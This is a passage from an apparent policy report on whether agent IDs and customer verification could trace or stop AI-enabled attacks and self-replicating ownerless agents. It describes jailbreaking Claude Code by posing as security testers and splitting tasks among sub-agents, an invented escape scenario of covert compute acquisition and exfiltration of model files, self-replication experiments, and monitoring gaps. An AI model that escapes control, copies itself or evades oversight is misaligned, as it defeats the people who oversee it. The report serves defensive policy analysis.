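
Attackers used that disguise in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that built attack software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an exploit, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

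The attackers got around Claude's training against harmful requests by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences. They also divided the work among sub-agents so that each task looked legitimate alone. At the campaign's peak, the software sent several requests a second. Anthropic noticed the attackers in mid-September because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

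Agent IDs probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic much in noticing the campaign, since it was already hosting the agents and could read their instructions. They might have helped afterwards. Anthropic banned the accounts over several days, which suggests that it couldn't immediately tell which ones belonged together. Linking the agents to a verified customer would have let it connect the accounts faster, unless the group had registered each one under a different name.

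Identification would have helped the victims even less. The group's software ran commands on its own dedicated machines, so the victims would have seen traffic from those machines and not from Anthropic. Inside the victims' networks, the agents used stolen credentials, and in one intrusion they created a new account so they could get back in. The attackers had no reason to attach an ID to any of this activity.

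Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much the account records contributed. An agent ID would have led investigators to an account that Anthropic already had. Investigators usually need other evidence to link an account to a government, such as servers the same group used in earlier attacks.

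The most useful missing information was whether the targets had agreed to a test, which an agent profile could have recorded. If Anthropic had accepted approval only from the owner of each network, the attackers would have had to forge about 30 approvals. Companies that issue security certificates already ask applicants to prove that they control a website, for example by placing a particular file on it. A model provider could require the same proof before letting an agent test a site. Honest testers normally have the owner's permission, so this would add little work for them. But the provider would still have to recognise when a series of small tasks amounted to a test.

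Cutting off the agents also may not have ended the spying. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could continue without Claude.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

A year later, attackers had less need for an account with a company like Anthropic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and blamed attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

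The most prominent of these programs is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer released in the summer as a tool for testing defences. It connects to almost any language model and turns a goal written in ordinary words into commands for agents. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. In the attackers' copies that the FBI analysed, the most common models were from DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are fairly cheap and showed no visible safeguards when users described an attack as a penetration test.

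DeepSeek sells access to its models and also publishes model files for download. If the attackers used its hosted service, DeepSeek may have logs, but foreign police would need its cooperation to get them. If they ran the models themselves, no provider has logs and nobody can revoke their access.

The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, but copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Even so, revoking an ID issued to the software would presumably have done as little as removing it from GitHub, because people with a copy can run it without permission.

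#### Stolen and resold access

With resold access, the provider does have an account, but it may not belong to the person using the agent. A reseller can collect stolen API keys or open accounts under false names, then charge others to use them. The provider's records then lead to the victim of the theft or to the reseller.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, shows how quickly thieves use stolen keys. The pseudonymous researcher planted fake login details for Amazon's cloud service on decoy machines. Over six days, one operator took 53 sets of them and tried to use them on Amazon's service for renting AI models within ten seconds of each theft. Amazon itself has described a larger campaign in which stolen keys paid for the agents that searched for more keys, as Baba Aissa (2026), in *Pirater pour survivre*, and Greig report.

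An agent ID could make such keys harder to reuse if every request also needed a signature that only the customer's own hardware could produce. The same protection is possible without identifying agents. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI.)

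Accounts that resellers open are harder to deal with. Providers could require resellers to identify their own customers, much as the FCC has proposed that telephone carriers vet the companies that send them calls. Illegal resellers would ignore the rule, so providers would have to look for signs of resale, such as one account serving hundreds of unrelated users, and close such accounts.

#### Labels that attackers choose

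Some attack software identifies itself, presumably by oversight. The FBI notes that traffic from ARTEX may contain its name, as in "artex-auth-pentest". A company can block that label, but an attacker can change it, and other attackers use reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". The thief in hrbrmstr's experiment rotated through as many as 473 false names in one run, including the names of OpenAI and Anthropic bots. A signature check would have exposed the impersonation but would not have shown who was responsible.

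Investigators traced one of the largest campaigns because the attackers were careless. The security company CrowdStrike found that attackers had used a single ARTEX controller against organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The controller intermittently exposed its files and its agents' transcripts to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered some transcripts. CrowdStrike blames a group linked to China for targeting more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

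| Part of the attack | 2025 campaign | Autumn 2026 attacks | What identification could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Accounts at Anthropic | Open models, or stolen and resold access | Hosted accounts, if the customer's details are genuine |
| Attack software | The group's own | ARTEX and similar programs | Almost nothing, because anyone can copy it |
| Traffic reaching the victim | From the attackers' machines | Often with false or changeable labels | Impersonation of companies that sign their traffic |
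| Logins at the victim | Stolen credentials | Often stolen credentials | The credential's owner, who may be innocent |

Ordinary security would have done more for most victims. According to Martin, the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later software may be stealthier. Because agents move so quickly, the FBI advises companies to have their systems cancel compromised credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to let staff review the decision later.

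These were mostly cases of espionage and theft. Someone who wanted to shut down hospitals or a power grid could use the same software and stolen logins, so identification would be no more likely to keep them out.

### Verifying the customer

Verifying a customer is different from identifying an agent. Customer verification establishes who is behind the account and, if the provider does it well, whether they have a good reason for wanting a dangerous capability. AI companies increasingly use it to decide who may use their models for sensitive work:

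- Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software. NCSC NZ's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, says the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems and web browsers.
- OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity, and companies apply for their teams, to use its models for security work with fewer restrictions.
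- OpenAI announced a special access programme for life science research in 2025. It offers vetted institutions a less restricted model for work such as biodefence.

Such programmes let the provider decide in advance which applicants may use the capability, which is easier than searching for a few attackers among millions of customers. The provider can take days to decide, phone an applicant's employer, and refuse anyone who can't explain what they need. The attackers of 2025 claimed to work for security companies. A phone call to those companies might have exposed them, whereas an agent ID would have shown whatever name they had given.

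Determined attackers can still get past identity checks. According to Greig, Amazon saw one campaign use live deepfake video to pass customer checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. An attacker could also steal a verified customer's account or work for a verified company. Agent IDs could help prevent misuse of a stolen account if the customer had registered its agents and the provider refused all others.

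The protection is also temporary. Open-weight models lag only months behind the leading closed models, so anyone refused a capability today may be able to download something similar within a year. The delay is valuable in cybersecurity because it gives software companies time to fix flaws. It helps less against a biological weapon because the human body can't be patched like software, and vaccines can take longer to develop and distribute.

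### Buying DNA and laboratory work

A language model can give advice about a pathogen, but making the pathogen also takes physical materials and laboratory work. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check both the sequence and the customer without knowing whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. A check at the point of sale also covers people whose agents carry no ID and people who don't use agents.

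In the United States, the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) tells researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that follow its rules. The companies must:

1. compare orders with known dangerous sequences;
2. check that a customer who orders one of these has a legitimate use for it;
3. report suspicious orders to the authorities;
4. keep records.

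The framework initially required companies to screen stretches of DNA as short as 200 letters, and the minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Similar checks are voluntary under British guidance from 2024.

The American framework works through research funding, so it doesn't bind a buyer who spends private money. That buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen, just as a scammer can look for a telephone company that doesn't ask for an ID. The framework also leaves out laboratories that run experiments for customers. A screening law covering every seller and every such laboratory would probably do more to prevent an attack than an agent ID.

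An ID is useful when an agent places the order. Suppose a university's agent orders a dangerous DNA sequence. The DNA company knows the university, but it may not know which scientist the agent works for or whether anyone approved the purchase. A good agent profile would include the scientist's name and any approval. In case an attacker had hijacked the agent, the company could then call the scientist on a number it already had. This would catch an order that nobody at the university intended. If the scientist was planning an attack, the approval would be genuine, and the company would have to rely on checking the sequence and the stated purpose of the order.

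IDs could also help companies notice when someone splits a suspicious order among them. If the agent has a different ID for each company (a pairwise ID), the companies would also need a shared identifier for the customer. If the customer used several names, the companies would have to compare the ordered sequences, which customers often want to keep confidential.

The most valuable extra information that Hadfield and colleagues want from agents in this field would be about the buyer and the order. Knowing which model the agent runs on, or how it performed in safety tests, barely helps the seller decide whether a customer should have a pathogen's DNA.

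### When tracing comes too late

Even a thorough customer check can approve the wrong person. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. Nearly seven years later, the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. He was an Army scientist whose job included working with anthrax, and he had died before prosecutors could charge him. A 2011 review by the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.

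If an attacker used an agent to buy materials today, the agent's ID and the seller's records might lead the police to the attacker within days. That could prevent a second attack or reveal accomplices.

Hackers who work for a government may expect no punishment even if investigators identify them. In the deterrence condition, a higher chance of tracing achieves almost nothing if the penalty is close to zero. *Microsoft* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies believe a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. The group was still active in November 2026, when Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed it among six groups that had used the software. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI's December warning named no culprits and announced no arrests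 or charges.

The government behind the hackers may have more to fear. States routinely spy on each other and accept some diplomatic trouble as a result, but a state that killed thousands of people could face sanctions or war. Reliable tracing might therefore deter a mass attack even though it doesn't deter espionage. Agent IDs would add little to tracing, because a state that wanted to avoid blame could run its own model without an ID or steal an ID. Investigators would have to depend on intelligence sources, captured servers and mistakes like the exposed ARTEX controller.

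## Could identification trace or stop an agent that copies itself and has no owner?

An ownerless agent may have no one directing it, unlike a state's hackers, who act on a government's orders. It runs on machines it has rented or broken into. If it can also copy itself, shutting down one machine does little to stop it.

METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the outcome as a self-sustaining population of copies that keeps running after its original task ends, without any principal's permission.

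An agent could reach that point by escaping. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, give an invented example:

1. An agent working inside an AI company covertly obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate.
2. It uses stolen credentials to copy its own model files to outside cloud servers.
3. Staff notice the unusual activity and try to isolate the agent, but several copies are already running elsewhere.
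4. The copies collect rewards for reporting software flaws, receive them in cryptocurrency, and rent more machines.

A developer could also release such an agent on purpose, to make money or as an experiment. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point to early partial versions such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Most of these projects depend on issuing novelty coins, so a change in one platform's rules can ruin them. Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of an agent operating outside human control when they published in June 2026.

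### How close models are to copying themselves

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could break into a server, install a model there with the software that runs it as an agent, and get the copy working. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it didn't refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused more than half of the time. The models installed an open-weight model because they can't copy themselves while their own files stay on their companies' servers.

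The open-weight models did copy themselves. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts and needs only one data-centre chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In a separate trial, the researchers gave it a single prompt and left it alone. It copied itself from machine to machine three times, through Canada, the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when they ended the trial.

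The researchers had made the break-ins easy. Each target had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences and a suitable chip, and the agent had its address. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that an agent can reach and break into. However, companies have released stronger models since May.

An agent that rents a machine doesn't have to break into one, but it may have to pass an identity check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which models could start cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but did not fully replicate themselves and struggled particularly with identity verification. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists passing identity checks among the tasks at which AISI saw models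 improve. Measured success on the simplified self-replication tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

An agent has to try to copy itself as well as be able to. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but Air and colleagues cite another experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under pressure from their operating conditions. A person who deliberately releases an agent can also tell it to replicate, as the researchers did in May.

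### Tracing a copy to its origin

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented deployer from the scam-call case, loses control of an agent, which starts 50 copies of itself on servers in a dozen countries. If the copies still use their Larkfield ID, a victim could trace them to Larkfield in an afternoon, and a court could then make Larkfield pay. But Larkfield can't switch the copies off, because it has no login for any of the servers. Reid and colleagues likewise describe copies whose actions people can still attribute to the organisation that first deployed them, but which nobody oversees any more.

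Bollinger and colleagues expect investigators to be able to trace an agent's lineage early on, but to find this harder as the agent acquires its own machines. Qu and colleagues add that copies may alter their own code and strategies until their behaviour no longer resembles anything the developer designed. Since tracing took days to months in most of the 2026 break-ins, the early period could easily pass before anyone looks.

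Even without an ID, an agent's model files can give a clue to its origin. An unaltered copy has the same files as the original, so a cloud company could compare a fingerprint of the files on a suspicious server with the fingerprints of known models. A match with a company's secret model would be alarming in itself, but a match with a popular open-weight model would mean little because thousands of honest users run the same files. An agent could also change the fingerprint by compressing or retraining the model.

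An agent's payments could be a better clue to who is behind it. Qu and colleagues describe three ways a developer might set up an agent's finances: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one with the developer, or each has its own but passes part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, many early agents that seem to have no owner will have a hidden beneficiary, whom investigators might find by following the payments. With a shared wallet, the developer could also cut off the copies' funds by emptying it.

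Knowing where an agent came from would help governments even if it didn't help stop the agent. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible proved key to shaping the international response. A government that mistook an escaped agent for a foreign attack might retaliate against a country that wasn't responsible. A stolen or forged agent ID could cause that mistake, so officials would need other evidence.

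### How quickly copies outrun revocation

If one agent doubles every six hours, the number of copies after *t* hours is

2<sup>*t*/6</sup>

If revocation takes 12 hours, there will be 4 copies by then, and if it takes four days, there will be 65,536. The formula assumes that every copy makes one new copy every six hours, that nobody shuts any down, and that machines never run out. Six hours isn't especially fast, since each copy in the May experiment took 30 to 60 minutes once the agent had a target. The assumption that every attempt succeeds is much less realistic. The table compares this 100% success rate with the 33% rate of Qwen3.6-27B and the 6% rate of a larger Qwen model on the third machine in a chain.

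| Time since the first agent escaped | Every attempt succeeds | 33% succeed | 6% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 day | 16 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 2 days | 256 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 4 days | 65,536 | About 100 | 2.5 |

Defenders can also remove copies. According to Qu and colleagues, a population persists when it gains new copies faster than people take old ones down. If every attempt to copy succeeds and defenders remove a share *q* of all copies at the end of each six hours, the population multiplies by 2 × (1 − *q*) every six hours. It shrinks only if they remove more than half. If they remove 40%, it grows by a fifth every six hours, and one copy becomes about 18 after four days.

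Identity checks that only slow an agent's copying can still make it die out if defenders are also removing copies. Suppose each copy tries to make one more every six hours, and defenders remove 40% of all copies in that time. Without identity checks, the population multiplies by 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, every six hours. If checks make half of the attempts fail, it multiplies by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, and on average dies out. If nobody were removing copies, the same checks would only slow the growth.

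Cost would also limit growth. At $1 to $2 an hour each, 65,536 copies would cost between $1.6 million and $3.1 million a day. In one case cited by Qu and colleagues, an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Renting one chip for a week costs $168 to $336. Thousands of copies selling the same kind of work would also drive down its price. Agents have become more capable since that case, and a copy that steals its computing power doesn't have to pay for it. Even so, growth must slow eventually, because there are too few machines. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and doubling every six hours for that long would produce over a trillion copies, far more than existing machines could run.

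#### What revocation would reach

If all the copies depend on one ID, a single revocation would lock them all out, whether there are 4 or 65,536. The number matters when each copy has its own ID or account. If one person needs an hour to shut down each copy, 4 copies take a morning and 65,536 take about 33 working years. A registry that recorded which agent created which could revoke the IDs of an agent and all its descendants at once. But a copy that dropped its old ID and found services that don't require one would escape the revocation.

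Services that check IDs also have to learn when an ID has been revoked. Reid and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to tell them all without a central provider in touch with each one. Decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which they consider a poor fit for long-running agents. But quick expiry is an advantage against ownerless agents. If an ID lapsed every day unless a person confirmed that the agent should continue, an agent with no owner would lose its ID within a day. Automatic renewal would undo this, because an escaped agent might still be able to use the renewal software.

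### What the agent has to buy or steal

An ownerless agent needs computing power, a model, some means of payment and usually some online accounts. A business supplying any of these could demand an agent ID or check its customer's identity. The customer check is usually more important here, because an ownerless agent can easily make up a name but has no legal identity.

| What the agent needs | What an identity check would do | Where the agent could go instead |
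|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Block it at companies that check carefully | Companies that ask less, or hacked servers |
| A hosted model | Block it, if the provider verifies customers | Another provider, stolen keys or an open-weight model |
| Bank payments | Block it from opening an account in its own name | Cryptocurrency, or a person who lends an account |
| Other online accounts | Delay it | Stolen logins or hired people |

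#### Computing power

An agent that has money but can't move between machines is easy to stop. Qu and colleagues observe that it depends on a particular host or an identity-checked account, so closing the account shuts it down however much money it has. An agent that can copy itself avoids this weakness if it can open accounts elsewhere, and some newer cloud services accept cryptocurrency.

Cloud companies would have to decide which customers to check. Checks on large rentals could catch an agent that runs one of the most capable models, which may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than smaller models. But Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip, so a rule that applied only to rentals of eight or more chips would miss an agent that runs it. Lowering the threshold to one chip would also cover every student who rents a chip for an afternoon. That might still be tolerable if the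 check took a few minutes and customers had to pass it only once.

Customer checks don't apply to servers that an agent breaks into. Strict checks on rentals would push agents towards hacking, which is how the copies in the May experiment spread. Hacking is harder for the agent because few vulnerable servers have the right chips, and it gives a server's owner a reason to look for the intruder. But an agent that might otherwise have paid for its servers would then harm someone with every copy it makes.

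#### Model access

Some agents wouldn't need their own copy of a model. Bollinger and colleagues note that an agent could rent a hosted model from one or more providers, and can currently do so under a pseudonym. Qu and colleagues name services, including OpenRouter, that accept cryptocurrency for access to models.

This kind of agent is the easiest to stop by checking customers. If 1,000 copies depend on one verified account, the provider can disable them all by closing that account. The agent could switch to another provider or use stolen keys, which thieves already use within seconds. It could also fall back on an open-weight model, which would probably make it less capable. That would help defenders somewhat, even though the agent would keep running.

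#### Payment

A bank that verifies its customers won't open an account for software, but cryptocurrency doesn't require a bank, because whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets essential to an independent agent because nobody can disable them at the protocol level. They also point to new payment systems, such as Google's AP2, that could let software pay without a human taking part.

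Checks by payment companies would therefore mostly push an ownerless agent into cryptocurrency. But a cloud company could accept cryptocurrency and still demand proof of identity, and an exchange could demand the same before converting cryptocurrency into dollars. The agent could still buy from any seller that doesn't identify customers who pay in advance.

#### Accounts

Stolen logins bypass any check that a service makes when a customer signs up. OpenAI's escaped agents used exposed logins to enter at least four public services on their way to Hugging Face, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). An agent that logs in this way looks to the service like an existing customer, at least until its behaviour shows otherwise.

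An agent could also pay people to open accounts, much as criminals use money mules. Platforms such as RentaHuman already let agents hire humans for tasks in the physical world. This would defeat many identity checks, but the police could question the people the agent hired. Recruiting them would also slow the agent down. If a cloud company allowed ten machines per verified customer, 65,536 copies would need more than 6,500 helpers, and some of them would probably tell someone about the arrangement.

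Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They add that even a few such agents could have a large effect, as early computer viruses did. The warning is fair when one copy is enough to cause a disaster, for example by helping somebody make a pathogen. But having fewer copies removes most of the danger if the harm depends on how many there are, as when they overload shared networks or take over servers.

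### Finding copies that carry no ID

Bollinger and colleagues asked how outsiders might notice an AI system that had slipped out of control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, investigations and intelligence. Their method relies mainly on open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from information that investigators can collect without secret access. They list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility and value. Five of them bear most directly on an agent that copies itself:

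| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic to companies that run hosted models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying between servers | Low, but high with regulators' access | High |
| Transcripts that users publish of AI disobeying or manipulating them | High | High |
| Habits shared by an agent's machines, such as the cloud companies it prefers | Medium | Medium |
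| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

The other seven include leaked keys in public code, reports to incident databases, and purchasing records that show an institution gradually handing decisions to an AI system.

#### Watching traffic to model providers

The interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to model providers. A few cloud companies run the most capable models, and an agent that uses one of these models has to contact its provider at every step of its reasoning. The provider might notice an account that works around the clock from a growing number of servers in different countries. It could then close the account without knowing who opened it.

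The tracing method that the specialists trusted most fails against agents that carry their own model. In the May experiment, each copy ran its model on the machine it had taken over and depended on nothing outside it once the transfer was complete, so the method would have missed all of them. It is better suited to agents that need a frontier model, which are also the more capable ones.

Bollinger and colleagues say that anyone can pursue their main methods without special powers or help from AI companies. This seems too optimistic for network traffic. By their own account, cloud companies and model providers can see that traffic, but the organisations now looking for dangerous AI behaviour cannot. They recommend that the companies share data with independent monitors.

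#### Hosting records and checks by cloud companies

Outsiders can search public records of websites' past addresses and security certificates. They could find a group of sites that appeared within hours of one another and have the same unusual setup. An agent that runs no public website and only makes outgoing connections might leave no such record.

Cloud companies can see more. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use, newly installed model-serving software and network scanning as signs of a replicating agent. But honest AI developers produce all of these signs every day, except the scanning. The agents in the experiment also moved their files in different ways and set up each copy differently, so a search for a fixed pattern would miss many of them.

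Customer checks would make these signs more useful. A cloud company that sees a new model server can phone a verified customer and ask about it. If nobody answers, or the customer has never heard of the server, the company has a good reason to suspend it. An agent ID would help show what was supposed to be running there, but a missing ID would be weak evidence of a problem until nearly every honest agent carried one.

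#### Published transcripts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has shown that one kind of open-source monitoring works on a large scale. It collected more than 183,000 user-published transcripts of conversations with AI systems and identified 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period.

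These incidents involved systems that people were still using. An ownerless agent has no user to publish a transcript, although somebody it contacts might. Transcripts are therefore more useful for warning that models are becoming inclined to escape than for finding copies that have already escaped.

#### How far the study can be trusted

Nobody has tested the 12 traces against a real ownerless agent, because nobody has confirmed that one exists. The ratings come from a small team that worked part-time for 12 weeks and chose its interviewees from the communities it could most easily reach. The study also doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse AI, so it doesn't assess how well the traces would work if a criminal released a replicating agent and helped it hide.

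Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that outsiders see less as agents move from cloud services to private machines. They still think monitoring is worth building now, while many agents depend on companies that can observe them. An agent ID doesn't help against a copy that runs without one, so monitoring, though unproven, might find copies that a registry would miss.

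### Switching the copies off

Knowing where a copy is running is more useful for stopping it than knowing its identity, because the machine's owner can usually turn the copy off even if nobody knows where the agent came from. An agent ID may help locate the copy, because a service that checks the ID can also record where the connection came from, unless the agent connects through a relay.

The alternatives are much worse when the locations are unknown. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND publication, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity:

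- **Nuclear explosions in space** could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the continental United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings might protect many of the computers, while other nuclear powers could take the explosions for an attack.
- **Shutting down the internet** would cripple essential services and probably wouldn't work completely. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, are American. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
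- **Releasing another AI** to hunt the first, or to compete with it for computing power, would be more precise. No such tool exists, and one strong enough to win might itself escape control.

Vermeer finds none of these reliable and stresses prevention. He does not analyse local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but he thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. His scenario assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, an ability far beyond that of the copies in the May experiment.

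Stopping an agent before it leaves is easier. Reid and colleagues recommend that deployers cap the number of instances, the resources they use and the total they can spend. If Larkfield's account could run no more than 20 instances, an agent couldn't start a 21st there, although the cap wouldn't apply to copies on other people's servers. OpenAI now tells staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). With copies doubling every six hours, a pause that quick would usually be in time, but only if the alarm went off. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, half escaped detection every time and only 8 were caught every time.

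Some companies sell a form of revocation as a kill switch. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single agent or for a company's entire account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true on systems that enforce the block, but a copy running on somebody else's server with stolen credentials doesn't depend on those systems.

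A more ambitious proposal would stop an agent without identifying it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If a cloud company lost control of its servers, the licensing body could refuse to renew the licences, and every copy of the agent on those chips would stop. Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that they would need stronger protection against sophisticated workarounds, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the technology in all cutting-edge chips. An agent could still use older chips without the mechanism. A hacked server would also have a valid licence, so the copy on it would keep running until somebody noticed the break-in or the licence expired.

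## Does the infrastructure have to exist before the first catastrophe?

Chip licences can stop an escaped agent only if the chips it runs on already contain the mechanism. Supporters can make a similar argument for agent IDs:

1. An ID works only if many services recognise it.
2. Persuading many services to recognise it takes years.
3. Nobody can recover records that nobody kept.
4. Nobody can attach IDs to agents that are already loose.
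5. The first catastrophe may come soon, or the world may never recover from it.

If all five premises are true, waiting for a catastrophe before building the system would be a serious mistake. Bollinger and colleagues make a similar argument for monitoring, noting that regulators usually learn from experience with a product, whereas a loss of control over AI may be irreversible. But their proposal doesn't depend on agent IDs, so it supports the fifth premise more than the first four. The best evidence on the second premise comes from three older systems.

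### The Legal Entity Identifier

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the firms that had traded with it struggled to add up what they stood to lose, and regulators were unsure of the consequences. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) partly blames this on the lack of a common standard for identifying companies in financial data. According to Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017), Morgan Stanley had roughly 3,500 subsidiaries and Lehman had 8,000, so as many as 28 million pairs of subsidiaries could have had dealings with each other.

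Governments responded with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for each company or other legal body that takes part in financial transactions. The G20 group of large economies backed the idea in 2011 and endorsed a design in June 2012. A foundation to run the system followed in 2014, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019). The European Union began to enforce its "no LEI, no trade" rule in January 2018, more than nine years after Lehman failed.

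That rule had a large effect. *The benefits of the Legal Entity Identifier for monitoring systemic risk* (Laurent, Kaminska and colleagues, 2021) reports that issuers had been handing out 1,000 to 3,000 codes a month and the figure reached 48,000 around the deadline. A European Central Bank loan database that accepted the codes without requiring them had no similar effect. By 2019, LEIs identified the reporting parties for nearly all privately traded derivatives by value in most of the countries that the Financial Stability Board reviewed. But even in Canada, the EU and the United States, only 2% to 7% of eligible organisations had an LEI.

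Many companies saw little reason to pay for a code that mostly helped regulators and large banks. Agent IDs would have the same problem, since deployers would bear much of the cost while police and fraud victims received much of the benefit.

The harm done by the delay is hard to estimate because no bank failed on Lehman's scale while the system was being built. A smaller failure tested the system in March 2021, when the codes were already widely used. Archegos, a firm that managed one American family's fortune, had used derivatives to bet heavily on a few companies' shares. It spread the bets over several banks, and none of them knew the total. When the shares fell, Archegos defaulted and the banks lost more than $10 billion.

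Regulators already had trade reports showing warning signs two months before Archegos defaulted, according to *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. Archegos's positions with banks in the European Economic Area grew by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the derivatives industry's association, ISDA, cites the study as evidence that regulators can usefully add up a firm's trades by LEI. But ESMA published the study 14 months after the default. Risk officers quoted in *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* doubted that the data would prevent a repeat, because only supervisors, and not the banks, could see it.

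Regulators eventually started looking for patterns. The Bank of England's *Shining a light on hidden leverage* (2025) describes a tool that flags large, fast-growing positions. The tool required heavy investment, processes about 100 million rows of data a day, and covers only trades involving a British party. The paper appeared nearly 17 years after Lehman failed. Getting companies to use the code took most of the first nine years, and many of the rest passed before regulators were routinely adding up the records. A registry of agents could have the same weakness if no one has a duty to look for patterns in it.

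### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Records of who had traded were scattered among exchanges and brokers, and regulators took nearly five months to publish a full reconstruction. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore ordered a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks each order for shares or share options from start to finish and links it to a customer.

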